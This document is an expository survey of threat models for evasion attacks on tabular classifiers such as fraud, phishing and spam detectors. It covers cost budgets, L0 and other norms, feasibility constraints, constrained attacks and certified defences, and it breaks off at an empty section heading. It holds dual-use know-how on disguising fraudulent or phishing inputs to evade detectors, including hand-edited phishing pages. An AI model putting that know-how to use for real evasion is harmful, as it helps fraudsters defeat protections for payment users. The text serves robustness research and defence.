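# Threat models for evasion attacks on tabular classifiers: L0, L1 and interval-rule attackers with cost budgets

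## What a threat model for evasion has to state

An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that a trained classifier assigns it the wrong class. Attacks that tamper with the training data or the model are called poisoning. Evasion matters wherever someone profits from a classifier's mistake. Many of these classifiers use tabular data, which consists of rows of named features such as an amount, an account age or a card type.

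A threat model states assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and budget, so that other people can check them. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) gives the example of a fraud detector that uses two features of a payment: the amount and the device that sent it. A fraudster starts with a $200 payment from an Android phone and changes the two values until the detector stops flagging it. Switching to an iPhone might be enough, or a smaller amount might get through. Whether either change exposes a weakness worth fixing depends on facts outside the detector, which the threat model has to cover: whether the fraudster already owns an iPhone, whether the smaller payment is still worth stealing, and whether the fraudster can find out which change works.

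### Goal, knowledge, permitted changes and budget

In fraud detection, the attacker wants a fraudulent payment to pass as legitimate and gains nothing from the opposite error. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, built the same asymmetry into their model of spam filtering, where the attacker can alter only malicious messages. With more than two classes, the threat model also has to state whether the attacker wants a particular wrong class or will accept any. It also has to state how far past the decision threshold the attacker tries to push the score. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, point out that a sample which only just crosses the threshold fails again as soon as the defender shifts it slightly. They therefore assume an attacker who crosses the threshold and then maximizes the margin, the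 distance between score and threshold, within the budget.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything, including the training data and architecture. Black-box attackers know little or nothing and can at most send inputs and read the predictions, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Dalvi and colleagues assumed full knowledge. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that unrealistic. They let their attacker see only whether the filter blocked each message, and supplied one blocked and one accepted message to start from. Against two spam filters, more than half the runs still ended with a disguised message whose cost was at most 17 percent above the minimum. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. These figures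 exclude the runs (16 percent against one filter, 28 percent against the other) in which the search never found a useful starting point.

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of classifier, are pretrained models that read labelled example rows, called the context, whenever they make a prediction. An attacker may therefore know the context as well as the weights. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) assumes a white-box attacker with access to both. This assumption is strong but useful to a defender, because knowledge helps an attacker find evasions without changing which ones exist. If no white-box attacker can evade a classifier within certain limits, an attacker who knows less cannot do so within the same limits.

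The permitted changes depend on the application. The feasible set contains the inputs that could occur in that application, given value ranges and dependencies between features. For example, a payment amount must be positive. Within that set, the attacker may control only some features. In a dataset of about 600,000 financial transactions, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change the type of payment card, the email domain and the type of device, three features for which they could describe a method of changing them and estimate its cost. The attacker may also be able to change a feature in only one direction. An attacker who hides malware in a PDF file can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, as Biggio and colleagues note, and an addition may shift several features at once. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues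 (2026) restrict the operator of a phishing site to edits that move a feature towards its legitimate value.

Experiments by Dalvi and colleagues suggest how much such rules can matter. In one setting, an ordinary spam filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages when nobody attacked it. When a spammer could make 20 one-word edits per message, the filter missed all 481 if the spammer could add words freely, and 408 if the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. The comparison is imperfect because the two attack scenarios also represent the text differently.

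The budget is the largest total cost the attacker may incur on one input. Setting it requires a cost function, which gives the attacker's cost of turning one input into another in dollars, hours, edited words or an abstract distance. A per-input budget doesn't account for losses that add up over many inputs. For example, *Adversarial classification* (2018) mentions fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to many small ones. Each small payment is a separate input with its own budget, so the threat model's author has to account for the total loss separately.

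### The perturbation set and robust accuracy

Write x for the original input and x′ for the altered one. The perturbation, delta, is the difference between them, x′ − x. The perturbation set A(x) contains every altered input that the attacker can reach from x. For an attacker with cost function c and budget K,

A(x) = { x′ in the feasible set : c(x, x′) ≤ K }.

Suppose that changing the device costs the fraudster $50, that each dollar taken off the payment loses the fraudster a dollar, and that the fraudster never raises the amount. With a budget of $60, A(x) contains every payment between $140 and $200 from the original phone, and every payment between $190 and $200 from another device.

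A classifier is robust on x if it gives the correct class to every member of A(x). An input that the classifier gets wrong before any attack never counts as robust. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the worst attack the threat model allows. When researchers search A(x) with a heuristic, they report the share still classified correctly after the worst attack found, which can be higher than the true robust accuracy but not lower.

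Robust accuracy is measured over all inputs, but Kireev and colleagues measure attack success rate only over inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack. If a classifier gets 95 of 100 inputs right and the attacker evades it on 19 of those 95, the success rate is 20 percent and the robust accuracy is 76 percent. A reader needs the ordinary accuracy to convert one figure into the other.

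### Four measures of a perturbation

Many threat models define the cost as a norm of delta, which is a standard measure of a vector's size. With four numeric features, delta = (3, −1, 0, 0) means that the attacker raises the first by 3, lowers the second by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Measure | Definition | Value for (3, −1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features changed | 2 |
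| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.16 |
| L-infinity | Largest single absolute change | 3 |

An attacker with a budget of 3 could make this change under L0 or L-infinity but not under L1 or L2. (Strictly, L0 is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same, but the name has stuck.)

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) describes how an attacker who tries to minimize each measure changes the features. Under L0, the attacker changes very few features but can move them any distance. Under L1, the attacker also tends to change few features, but the distance counts. Under L2, the changes are smaller and less concentrated, and under L-infinity, the attacker spreads them uniformly to keep the largest as small as possible. With binary features, most of these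 differences disappear because every change has size 1. L1 then equals L0, L2 ranks perturbations in the same order as L0, and L-infinity equals 1 for any change.

### Trees, stumps and ensembles

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, count decision tree ensembles among the best methods for problems outside perception and language, which is why so much work on tabular evasion concerns them.

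A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, each usually comparing one feature with a threshold, until the input reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. Changing a feature can alter the prediction only if its value crosses a threshold on the input's path.

A decision stump is a decision tree with a single test on one feature. "Flag the payment if the amount is at least $500" is a stump, and an attacker can evade it only by changing the amount.

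A tree ensemble combines many trees. Those in a random forest typically vote, while boosted trees produce numbers that add up to a score. To evade the ensemble, the attacker must change enough votes or move the score past the decision threshold, and one change that uses little of the budget may affect many trees at once.

### The cheapest evasion and the fixed budget

Given a cost function, an analyst can pose two problems about an input x. The first is to minimise c(x, x′) over feasible inputs x′ that the classifier labels differently from x. Kantchelian and colleagues solve this problem for tree ensembles, with a norm as the cost. Lowd and Meek call the minimum the minimal adversarial cost, and Allagan and colleagues call it the minimal evasion cost. The second problem is to fix a budget K and decide whether A(x) contains any input that evades the classifier. Kireev and colleagues set up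 their attacks this way.

Let m(x) be the minimum cost of an evasion on input x. Knowing m(x) is enough to answer the budget problem for every K. If m(x) ≤ K, the minimum-cost evasion lies in A(x), and the answer is yes. If m(x) > K, every evasion exceeds the budget, and the answer is no. Conversely, one can find m(x) from yes-or-no answers alone by binary search over K. Allagan and colleagues use whole-number costs and search up to 18, so five such answers would be enough to find m(x) or show that it exceeds 18.

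When features are continuous, there may be no cheapest evasion. Against the stump above, a fraudster with a $600 payment evades by reducing it by any amount greater than $100, but not by exactly $100, so the cost can get arbitrarily close to $100 without reaching it. Restricting payments to whole cents removes the problem.

Dalvi and colleagues rely on this link between the two problems. Their attacker first computes the lowest-cost disguise for a message, then uses it only if it costs less than the gain from getting the message through, so the gain serves as the budget. Biggio and colleagues' attacker also addresses the budget problem, pushing the score as far as possible within a maximum distance. If that attack succeeds, it shows only that m(x) is at most that distance.

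The minimum evasion cost for each sample in a test set is more informative than a yes-or-no result at one budget, because it gives the result at every budget. Allagan and colleagues report, for each budget B, the share of detected phishing sites whose minimum evasion cost is more than B. With all 30 features and their basic price list, 31 percent of the sites had an evasion at cost 1, and the median cost among evadable sites was 2. A test at a budget of 1 alone would have shown 69 percent of the sites still detected, but not that a budget of 2 is enough for at least half of the evadable sites to escape detection.

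### From cost to norms and back

Early researchers modelled evasion in terms of cost. Dalvi and colleagues assigned a cost to each change of a feature's value and added these up. Lowd and Meek used a weighted sum of absolute differences, which is L1 with a per-unit cost for each feature. By cost they meant value lost to the attacker. For example, a disguised advertisement sells less, and a fraudster who skips certain purchases to avoid detection loses the proceeds.

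Image research shifted threat models from the attacker's cost to norms. NIST dates this shift to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues, working on image classifiers, and Biggio and colleagues independently used gradient-based optimisation to construct evasions. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the L2 norm of the perturbation, and later attacks on images also used L0 and L-infinity. Researchers used a small norm as a proxy for a change that a person would not notice, and the usual perturbation set became a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of x. Biggio and colleagues still wrote that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort or cost, but Kireev and colleagues judge that the field largely abandoned this idea.

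Imperceptibility is a poor limit on attacks against tabular data. Kireev and colleagues ask whether a change from $200 to $201 or from Android to iPhone is imperceptible, and why a defender should ignore a jump from $200 to $2,000 if it evades the detector. Calzavara and colleagues argue that norm-based distance limits do not easily handle features that can change in only one direction, features the attacker cannot change, or categorical features. They instead assign costs to a list of changes to individual features and give the attacker a total budget. Kireev and colleagues use a general cost function, which can be measured in dollars.

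Both groups present their models as broader than the norms. A cost function can be a norm, and Calzavara and colleagues can represent an L0 attacker with their rules. Costs are still hard to set. Kireev and colleagues concede that a defender may not know the attacker's exact capabilities and must estimate a lower bound on the costs from domain knowledge, much as a user of norms must choose an acceptable distance.

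Recent work has also not fully returned to cost-based budgets. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measures evasion on network-traffic data under L-infinity budgets. It puts the features on a common scale and lets the attacker alter every retained feature. In one test against XGBoost, a widely used implementation of boosted trees, a budget of 0.50 gave an evasion rate of 64.7 percent, compared with 26.1 percent for random noise with the same budget. According to the paper, these rates describe the model's susceptibility in feature space, and a successful perturbation may not correspond to traffic anyone could send.

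## Deciding which features can change, and in what units

Before choosing a norm, the modeler has to decide what the attacker can do to each feature. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts the necessary facts into four types: which features the attacker cannot change, the lower and upper bounds of feature values, whether each feature is continuous, discrete or categorical, and which numerical relationships hold between features. Its rules can refer to a feature's original value, so the modeler can also restrict the direction of change, for example by requiring the new amount to be no larger than the old one.

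For a payment-fraud detector with five features, the list might look like this:

| Feature | How the attacker changes it | Direction and range | What changes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment amount | Takes less money | Down, but above zero | Total spent in the last hour |
| Device | Uses another phone | Any device on the market | Browser, if recorded |
| Account age | Buys an older account | Up, as far as sellers offer | The account's payment history |
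| Card | Uses another stolen card | Any card the fraudster holds | Issuer, network, every count kept per card |
| Total spent in the last hour | Only through payments | Follows from the payments | Ratios that use the total |

The second column matters because a feature is easy to misjudge until someone names a way to change it. In an experiment on detecting Twitter bots, Kireev and colleagues treat account age as changeable, even though nobody can make an existing account older, because they assume that a bot operator can buy accounts on darknet markets. They treat likes and retweets as changeable too, since they assume these can also be bought there. In their home-loan dataset, they let the applicant change 28 of 33 features, including the time of the loan appointment.

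### Feasible rows and the true class

The bounds, types and relationships define the feasible set, but an attacker may not be able to reach every input in it. For example, customers aged 70 exist, but a fraudster who holds a 30-year-old's card cannot make its owner 70. A row with the age changed to 70 is therefore feasible but lies outside the perturbation set.

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually also require that the altered image still belong to its original class. If a perturbation turned a handwritten 3 into an 8, a classifier that answered 8 would be right. Kireev and colleagues drop this condition for tabular data and require only feasibility. They argue that an attack is a valid threat whenever a feasible input achieves the attacker's goal within the budget, so excluding attacks that change the true class would only hide threats.

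A payment, for example, is fraudulent because of who made it, and the row may not show that. A disguised payment of $190 from an iPhone may match thousands of legitimate payments in every feature and still be theft. A threat model that allowed only rows that still looked like fraud would exclude the best disguises. The argument is weaker for lending. An applicant who pays off a debt before applying may have become more likely to repay, so the approval may be correct, whereas moving the appointment to another hour doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay. A threat model for lending should state whether it counts an applicant who pays off a debt as an attacker.

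### A budget needs units

The units of each feature affect what an L1 attacker can do with a given budget. For example, an attacker with a budget of 5 might be able to alter two features of a loan application, income and months in the current job. If the dataset records income in euros, the attacker can add €5 to the income or five months to the job. If it records income in thousands of euros, the attacker can add €5,000 or five months. One month therefore uses as much of the budget as €1 in the first case and €1,000 in the second. L2 and L-infinity budgets also depend on the units, but an L0 budget does not, because it counts only how many features change.

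The usual remedy is to divide each feature by a measure of its spread, as *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* does when it puts network-traffic features on a common scale. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, divide by the range. With R_i for the range of feature i, they measure the size of a perturbation as

max over i of |delta_i| / R_i,

where i runs over the numeric and ordinal features, and they set the limit at 1/30. Euros and thousands of euros now give the same attacker. The limit still depends on the sample, however. If incomes in the data run from zero to €200,000, the attacker can change an income by about €6,700. One added record of €1 million raises that to about €33,300. The standard deviation reacts less to a single extreme record in a large dataset, but it also changes with the sample.

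Readers also need to know which scale a paper used. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes its L-infinity budget of 0.5 as half of each feature's range. But it also says that numeric features are standardised by z-score, and on that scale 0.5 means half a standard deviation, which is usually a much smaller change.

The same scaled budget can also be stricter on one dataset than on another. Using the budget of 0.5, He and colleagues ran two standard gradient attacks on six datasets and counted how many altered rows were outliers. The rate was 0 percent for all three classifiers on electricity-market data and 100 percent for all three on phishing data. They identified outliers with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a short code and rebuilds the row from it, by flagging rows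 whose codes lay far from those of the training data. Their own attack works inside the same network, so the measure is not independent of their method, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 0 and 100 percent.

Scaling gives features comparable spreads, but it doesn't account for how hard each one is for an attacker to change. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, Melo, Bravo and colleagues interviewed domain experts before assigning costs to the changes a card fraudster could make. On a scale where making every change at its maximum costs 100 in total, faking a location costs 4 and switching to a different stolen card costs 49. Faking a location has a low cost even when the latitude and longitude change by their full range, because a virtual private network can supply the new location.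 For the payment amount, the cost grows with the logarithm of the factor by which it changes, so doubling a payment of €50 costs as much as doubling one of €500, and the choice of currency unit doesn't matter. They describe their values as well motivated but illustrative.

Ben-Tov and colleagues defend scaling each feature by its range as an automatic proxy for effort that they can apply to any dataset without an expert. That is a good reason to use it when comparing attacks across many public datasets. Someone protecting one deployed classifier can ask how much effort each change takes, and then has little reason to use the features' ranges to weigh changes against each other.

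### What it costs to change a category

Most classifiers need numeric inputs, so analysts often one-hot encode a categorical feature. Each category gets its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. With the columns Android, iPhone and desktop, an Android phone is (1, 0, 0) and an iPhone is (0, 1, 0). Switching from Android to iPhone gives delta = (−1, 1, 0), which alters two columns. A switch from one country to another also alters exactly two columns, even if the feature has 300 countries.

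| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch one category, one-hot encoded | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Flip a yes/no feature stored in one column | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move a scaled numeric feature by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An L0 attacker with a budget of 1 cannot change the device, but can flip a yes/no feature or move a numeric feature any distance. An L-infinity attacker needs a budget of at least 1 to change any category, and with that budget can change all of them at once.

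One repair is to count columns that encode the same feature as one feature, so that a switch has an L0 distance of 1. Another is to halve the L1 distance over those columns. Kireev and colleagues do this when they train classifiers against attacks, then multiply the result by the cost of the cheapest feasible switch. If that cost is 2, the formula gives every switch a cost of ½ × 2 × 2 = 2. Because it uses the cheapest switch, it never overstates the attacker's cost. Neither repair stops a gradient attack from producing a row such as (0.4, 0.6, 0), which describes no device, so the threat model must also require exactly one 1 among the columns.

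Researchers disagree about whether L2 suits data with both numerical and categorical features. He and colleagues argue that switching a category moves a sample a large, fixed L2 distance, while numeric changes can deceive the same model with a much smaller budget, so an attack must either severely restrict categorical changes or allow disproportionately large numeric ones. They use this argument to motivate their method but do not measure the effect. Simonetto and colleagues chose L2, with a budget of 0.5, because they consider it suitable for both kinds of feature.

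The arithmetic supports He and colleagues wherever the data contain unscaled one-hot columns. Switching one category moves the input an L2 distance of 1.41, so a budget of 0.5 rules out every switch. A budget of 1.41 allows one switch, but it also allows a z-scored income to change by 1.41 standard deviations, or about €28,000 if the standard deviation is €20,000. L2 is defined for both kinds of feature, but it treats a category switch as equal to an income change whose size nobody chose. Shrinking the one-hot columns changes that size, so choosing how far to shrink them means deciding how large an income change should count the same as one switch.

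### When one action moves several features

Fraud detectors rely heavily on totals, counts and averages computed from raw records. Melo and colleagues give the example of a card with spending of 1,200 in the last hour, including the current payment of 100. If the fraudster cuts the payment to 50, the hourly total falls to 1,150. This single action has L0 = 2 and L1 = 100 when measured on the detector's features, but L0 = 1 and L1 = 50 when measured on the raw payment.

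A threat model can also overstate what an attacker can do. Suppose the detector uses the number of payments made with a card in the last 24 hours. An L0 attacker who edits the detector's features can change this count from 5 to 12 at a cost of 1. A real fraudster would have to bring seven more payments into the 24-hour window, and each would affect other totals. Some edited values may not correspond to any set of payments.

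Melo and colleagues therefore define changes and costs on the raw records and recompute the detector's features afterwards. When the attacker switches to another card, all the card's attributes are replaced at once by those of a card drawn at random from the data, and the payment count resets to 1. Sums are easy to update exactly. Changes to a payment's time are harder to handle because they alter which payments fall inside each window, so they estimate the new values, using hourly averages for busy groups, such as a large merchant, and a regression model for small groups. They discarded the totals and counts they could not estimate well, after checking that the classifier's performance did not drop significantly without them.

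This approach requires the raw records and the code that turns them into features. Kireev and colleagues did not have the original tweets behind their Twitter data, so they could not compute how an attack would change three of the features, and they dropped those three. More generally, they avoided features that depend on one another and treated the changeable ones as independent.

### Learning the dependencies from data

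Ben-Tov and colleagues built CaFA for analysts who have a dataset but no expert to write the rules. They use denial constraints, a tool from database research. Each constraint lists conditions that cannot all hold together. For instance, a web page cannot have 100 percent of its links empty and 20 percent leading to other sites.

They mine such constraints from the training data with FastADC, an existing algorithm. They tolerate a violation rate of up to 1 percent per constraint, so that a few malformed rows do not eliminate a useful constraint. Each constraint compares two rows, so checking an altered row means comparing it with training rows. They rank the constraints by brevity, support in the data and rarity of violations, keep the best 5,000, and pair each with the one training row that fits it best.

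The attack then runs in two stages. In the first, a gradient search called TabPGD looks for a row that fools the classifier. It scales its steps to each feature's range, keeps integer features whole and gives each categorical feature exactly one category. If the result violates a mined constraint, the second stage repairs it with Z3, a logic solver. CaFA frees a few features, fixes the others and has Z3 find values that satisfy every constraint, using binary search to keep the number of freed features small. Z3 doesn't use the classifier, so the repaired row may no longer fool it.

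Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on three datasets against a standard neural network. The table gives the share of test rows whose altered versions both fooled the network and satisfied the mined constraints.

| Dataset | TabPGD alone | TabPGD with solver repair |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| Bank marketing | 9.9% | 28.4% |
| Adult income | 16.3% | 32.5% |

On the phishing data, the repair reduced the share of altered rows that fooled the network from 99.8 to 78.5 percent, but raised the share that satisfied the constraints from 19.4 to 88.5 percent. Even without the solver, a variant of TabPGD that also minimises the number of changed features raised the share that satisfied the constraints to 47.4 percent, presumably because changing fewer features disturbs fewer dependencies.

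These rates depend on how accurate the constraints are. On the bank data, 88.3 percent of real test rows satisfied the chosen set of constraints, so the other 11.7 percent counted as impossible although they were real. When the researchers deliberately broke known rules in valid rows, the constraints caught 75.1 percent of the broken rows. A much larger set caught all of them, but only 14.4 percent of real rows satisfied it. The choice of constraints also changes the measured robustness. CaFA's success on the bank data fell from about 78 percent under a weak set to about 30 percent under a set that struck a good balance between rejecting real rows and missing broken ones.

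Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried the attacks on 11 real phishing sites by editing the pages and addresses by hand. For one site, the attack required lengthening the address by one character, removing one digit from it and adding an email function, which they placed in code that never runs. They evaded the detector with up to about 55 percent of the sites. Following the mined constraints worked no better than simply changing few features, because the mining had missed subtle dependencies between the proportions of different kinds of link. With 11 sites this is weak evidence, but it is the only part of the study that tests whether "feasible" rows correspond to pages someone can build.

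### Two ways to get the list wrong

If the threat model allows impossible rows, the classifier looks weaker than it is. PGD, a standard gradient attack from image research, fooled the phishing network on 100 percent of the test rows, which would put the network's robust accuracy at zero. But only 0.3 percent of the altered rows satisfied the mined constraints. An analyst can catch this problem by checking the altered rows for fractional categories or lengths, or for totals that don't match their parts.

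Discarding the impossible rows after the attack is not enough. On the phishing data, that would leave a success rate of 0.3 percent, whereas CaFA found feasible evasions for 67.0 percent by taking the constraints into account. Simonetto and colleagues count every invalid attack as a failure, which is correct from the attacker's point of view but means that a high robust accuracy may reflect a poor search. Sheatsley and colleagues reached 60 percent success on phishing data and concluded that constraints make classifiers considerably harder to attack, but CaFA later reached 87.6 percent with the same type of constraint.

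The opposite mistake is to freeze a feature that the attacker can change, which makes the classifier look stronger than it is. This is harder to notice because every attack in the results is possible, and the results don't show which attacks were left out. If a bot detector relies on account age and the threat model freezes it, the test cannot include an operator who buys old accounts. Freezing a feature because its dependencies are hard to model has the same effect.

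A false dependency rule also excludes real attacks. For the bank data, Ben-Tov and colleagues took as known that anyone with an administrative job has secondary education. Every row in the dataset complies, but an administrator could have a university degree. Another of their rules requires students to be single and at most 35, and 0.2 percent of the rows break it. Before enforcing a rule, an analyst should ask what would prevent an attacker from submitting a row that violates it. To find features that were wrongly frozen, the analyst can unfreeze each frozen feature in turn, rerun the attack and look for a drop in robust accuracy. If the drop is large, the analyst should look for evidence that the feature can't change, for example by checking whether it changed in past cases of evasion.

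## Limiting how many features change: the L0 attacker

Once the modeler has listed the changeable features, the simplest budget is a count. An L0 attacker with budget k can change at most k features of an input, each by any amount:

A(x) = { x′ in the feasible set : x′_i ≠ x_i for at most k features i }.

The attacker also chooses which features to change. With 57 features and k = 3, there are 29,260 possible triples. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) recommends L0 when a perturbation can reach only a few features. But if the attacker can reach only three known features, freezing the other 54 is more accurate, because a budget of 3 over all 57 would include impossible attacks.

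Kantchelian and colleagues also allow a different cost for each feature. Changing feature i costs alpha_i, whatever the amount, and the total is

c(x, x′) = Σ alpha_i · 1[x′_i ≠ x_i],

where 1[x′_i ≠ x_i] is 1 if feature i changes and 0 if it doesn't. If every alpha_i is 1, the total is the plain count. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, suggest large weights for features that are hard to change or crucial to the attacker's gain. Suppose a false address costs a loan applicant €20 and a forged payslip costs €200. With €100, the applicant can claim to live anywhere but cannot raise the stated salary by even one euro.

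### When a fixed cost per feature is realistic

A fixed cost makes sense when the attacker pays to gain control of a feature, regardless of how much they then change it. A forged payslip probably costs about the same whether it adds €500 or €5,000 to the salary.

The L0 attacker can also model compromised data sources. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, describe a network in which a different sensor measures each feature. An attacker who takes over one sensor can report any value for its feature but cannot change the others. If one source supplies several features, the budget should count sources rather than features.

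Limiting the number of changed features is a poor budget when changing more of them takes no extra effort. Someone filling in an unverified online form can falsify ten fields as easily as two, so a limit of k = 2 would exclude real attacks.

### Yes/no features and mixed tables

When every feature is 0 or 1, L1 equals L0. This also holds with weights, because a feature can change by only one unit, so a cost of alpha_i per unit equals a fixed cost of alpha_i. L-infinity is 1 for any change, so the minimum L-infinity cost of evasion is 1 for every input the attacker can evade, and it can't be used to tell which inputs are harder to evade.

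L0 and L1 distances are equal here because the features are coded as 0 and 1. If an analyst divides each feature by its standard deviation, flipping a feature that is 1 in half the rows moves it by 2, while flipping one that is 1 in a tenth of the rows moves it by 3.3. Flipping the rarer feature then uses more of an L1 attacker's budget, but L0 still counts each flip as one change.

Hammoudeh and Lowd consider L0 particularly well suited to tabular data because the features differ in type and scale. Switching the device and altering the payment amount each count as one change, so the two don't need a common scale. A distance budget can rule out one type of change entirely, as a small L2 budget does with one-hot categories. Similarly, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies predictions on network traffic within an L2 distance of at most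 0.15, but a yes/no feature has to move by 0.5 to flip. The paper calls its certificate conservative for these features because no attacker within the budget can flip one. For the same reason, the certificate offers no protection against an attacker who can flip one in real traffic.

Counting changed features is not neutral either, since a €1 change in the amount counts the same as a new phone. Weights can make the new phone count for more, but a €1 change in the amount still counts the same as a €1,000 change.

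### What a count leaves out

If nothing limits the size of each change, an L0 attacker can set features to absurd values. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the attacker can change one feature with a nonzero weight by any amount in either direction, that feature alone can push the score past the threshold. Robust accuracy is then zero at k = 1 for every such classifier.

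Trees are less sensitive to this problem because every value beyond a feature's last threshold leads to the same leaf. But ranges still matter. If a tree tests whether income exceeds €180,000 and the applicant can credibly claim at most €90,000, an attacker with no range limit can reach a branch that the applicant cannot.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, give each changeable feature an interval of possible values. They show that an L0 attacker who can change up to k features can lower a linear score by at most the sum of the k largest single-feature reductions. Suppose the score is 5.7 above the threshold, and three features can lower it by at most 3, 2.5 and 1. Changing two features lowers the score by at most 5.5, so no attack with k = 2 succeeds.

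Looser descriptions of the same attacker overestimate the possible reduction. A box constraint allows a reduction of 6.5 because all three features can change. A scaled L1 limit, which measures each change as a fraction of the distance to the end of the feature's range, allows 2 × 3 = 6 because the attacker can use the whole budget on the strongest feature and exceed its range. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen used the exact bound to speed up an L0 checker for image classifiers by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07 on its hardest benchmarks.

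Even with ranges, L0 doesn't measure how much work a change takes. Yang and Chen give an example of a spam email that must get past two of three small decision trees. One disguise reduces the dollar signs and cuts the capital letters from 100 to 64. Another reduces the dollar signs by the same amount and lowers the measures for exclamation marks from 0.4 to 0.378 and for "000" from 0.3 to 0.25. The first disguise has the lower L0 cost because it changes two features instead of three, although removing 36 capital letters may well be more work than trimming a few symbols.

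A single action, such as switching cards, can also count as many changes because it alters several of the detector's features. A limit of k = 3 may rule out the switch. Raising the limit to k = 10 may allow it, but also allows any combination of ten unrelated edits. Defining changes on the raw records, as Melo and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

### Certificates from separate groups of features

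Checking whether an L0 attacker can evade an ordinary tree ensemble is NP-complete, although Wang and colleagues give a fast exact method for ensembles of stumps. A defender can avoid this computation by splitting the features into disjoint groups, training one model on each group and taking a vote. Each feature affects only one model, so an attacker who changes k features can alter at most k votes.

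Suppose 11 models vote 8 to 3. Each altered vote moves from the leading class to the other, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction stays the same after two altered votes (6 to 5) but changes after three (5 to 6), so the certificate is k = 2. In general, the certificate is half the gap, rounded down. If the gap is even, the certificate also depends on the tie rule. A 7 to 3 vote becomes a tie after two altered votes, so the certificate is 2 if ties go to the current prediction and 1 otherwise.

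This certificate holds for changes of any size, so it needs no ranges. It is pessimistic because it assumes that changing any feature flips the vote of the model that uses it, and that every changed feature belongs to a different group. It guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a wrong prediction can have a certificate too.

All the features that one attacker action changes should be in the same group, so that the certificate is a count of actions. If an analyst assigns one-hot columns to groups at random, switching a single category can alter two votes. If a card's attributes are spread across six groups, using a new card can alter six votes.

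*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, describes a defence that splits the features differently, with one model for features the attacker can modify directly, one for features that depend on others and one for features nobody can alter. If these models decided by simple majority, an attacker whose edits also changed the dependent features could control two of the three votes, so counting votes would give no guarantee against even one such edit.

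*Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to decision trees. For an attacker who changes k features, the method splits the features into 2k + 1 groups and trains one tree on each, so most trees remain unaffected. The majority vote can still be wrong if some trees make mistakes without an attack. With five trees, one of them already wrong, an attacker who changes two features can turn a correct 4-to-1 vote into an incorrect 2-to-3 vote. To improve accuracy, the method repeats the process with new random groups and combines all the trees.

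The table compares an ordinary random forest with their partitioned forest. The partitioned forest uses 11 groups, enough for k = 5.

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | One feature changed | Two features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (email) | Random forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Spambase (email) | Partitioned forest | 86% | 83% | 77% |
| Breast Cancer | Random forest | 96% | 91% | 80% |
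| Breast Cancer | Partitioned forest | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| Wine | Random forest | 98% | 87% | 15% |
| Wine | Partitioned forest | 95% | 92% | 79% |

A result from Yang and Chen helps explain the collapse on Spambase. They trained a random forest of 100 trees on this dataset, and 9 of the 57 features each appeared in at least 80 trees. In the partitioned forest, a feature can appear in at most 9 of the 99 trees.

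A classifier that always predicts the more common class is a useful comparison, since no attacker can change its prediction. Its accuracy would be about 61 percent on Spambase, higher than the random forest's after the attacker changes one feature. On Wine it would be 73 percent, so the partitioned forest's 79 percent is only a small gain, especially on a test set of about 59 rows.

These accuracies come from a slow search over possible attacks. Calzavara and colleagues also compute a quick lower bound by assuming that changing a feature makes every correct tree that tests it on the way to its prediction wrong. When the attacker can change two features on Breast Cancer, the forest with 11 groups has a bound of 89.2 percent, close to the true 90.0 percent. With three groups, the bound is zero although the true figure is 67.0 percent, because each feature can appear in a third of the trees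 and two features might therefore affect a majority.

With more groups, each model has less information. Wine has only 13 features, so with 11 groups most trees get only one feature. Splitting also hides interactions between features in different groups. If large payments are suspicious only from new accounts, a model given the amount but not the account age cannot learn this.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes tree ensembles without strict separation, in which trees can share a feature if their thresholds for it are so far apart that the attacker can use it against only one tree. This requires a limit on the size of each change, so it doesn't help against an L0 attacker, who can cross all of the feature's thresholds at once.

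### Certificates from hiding features at random

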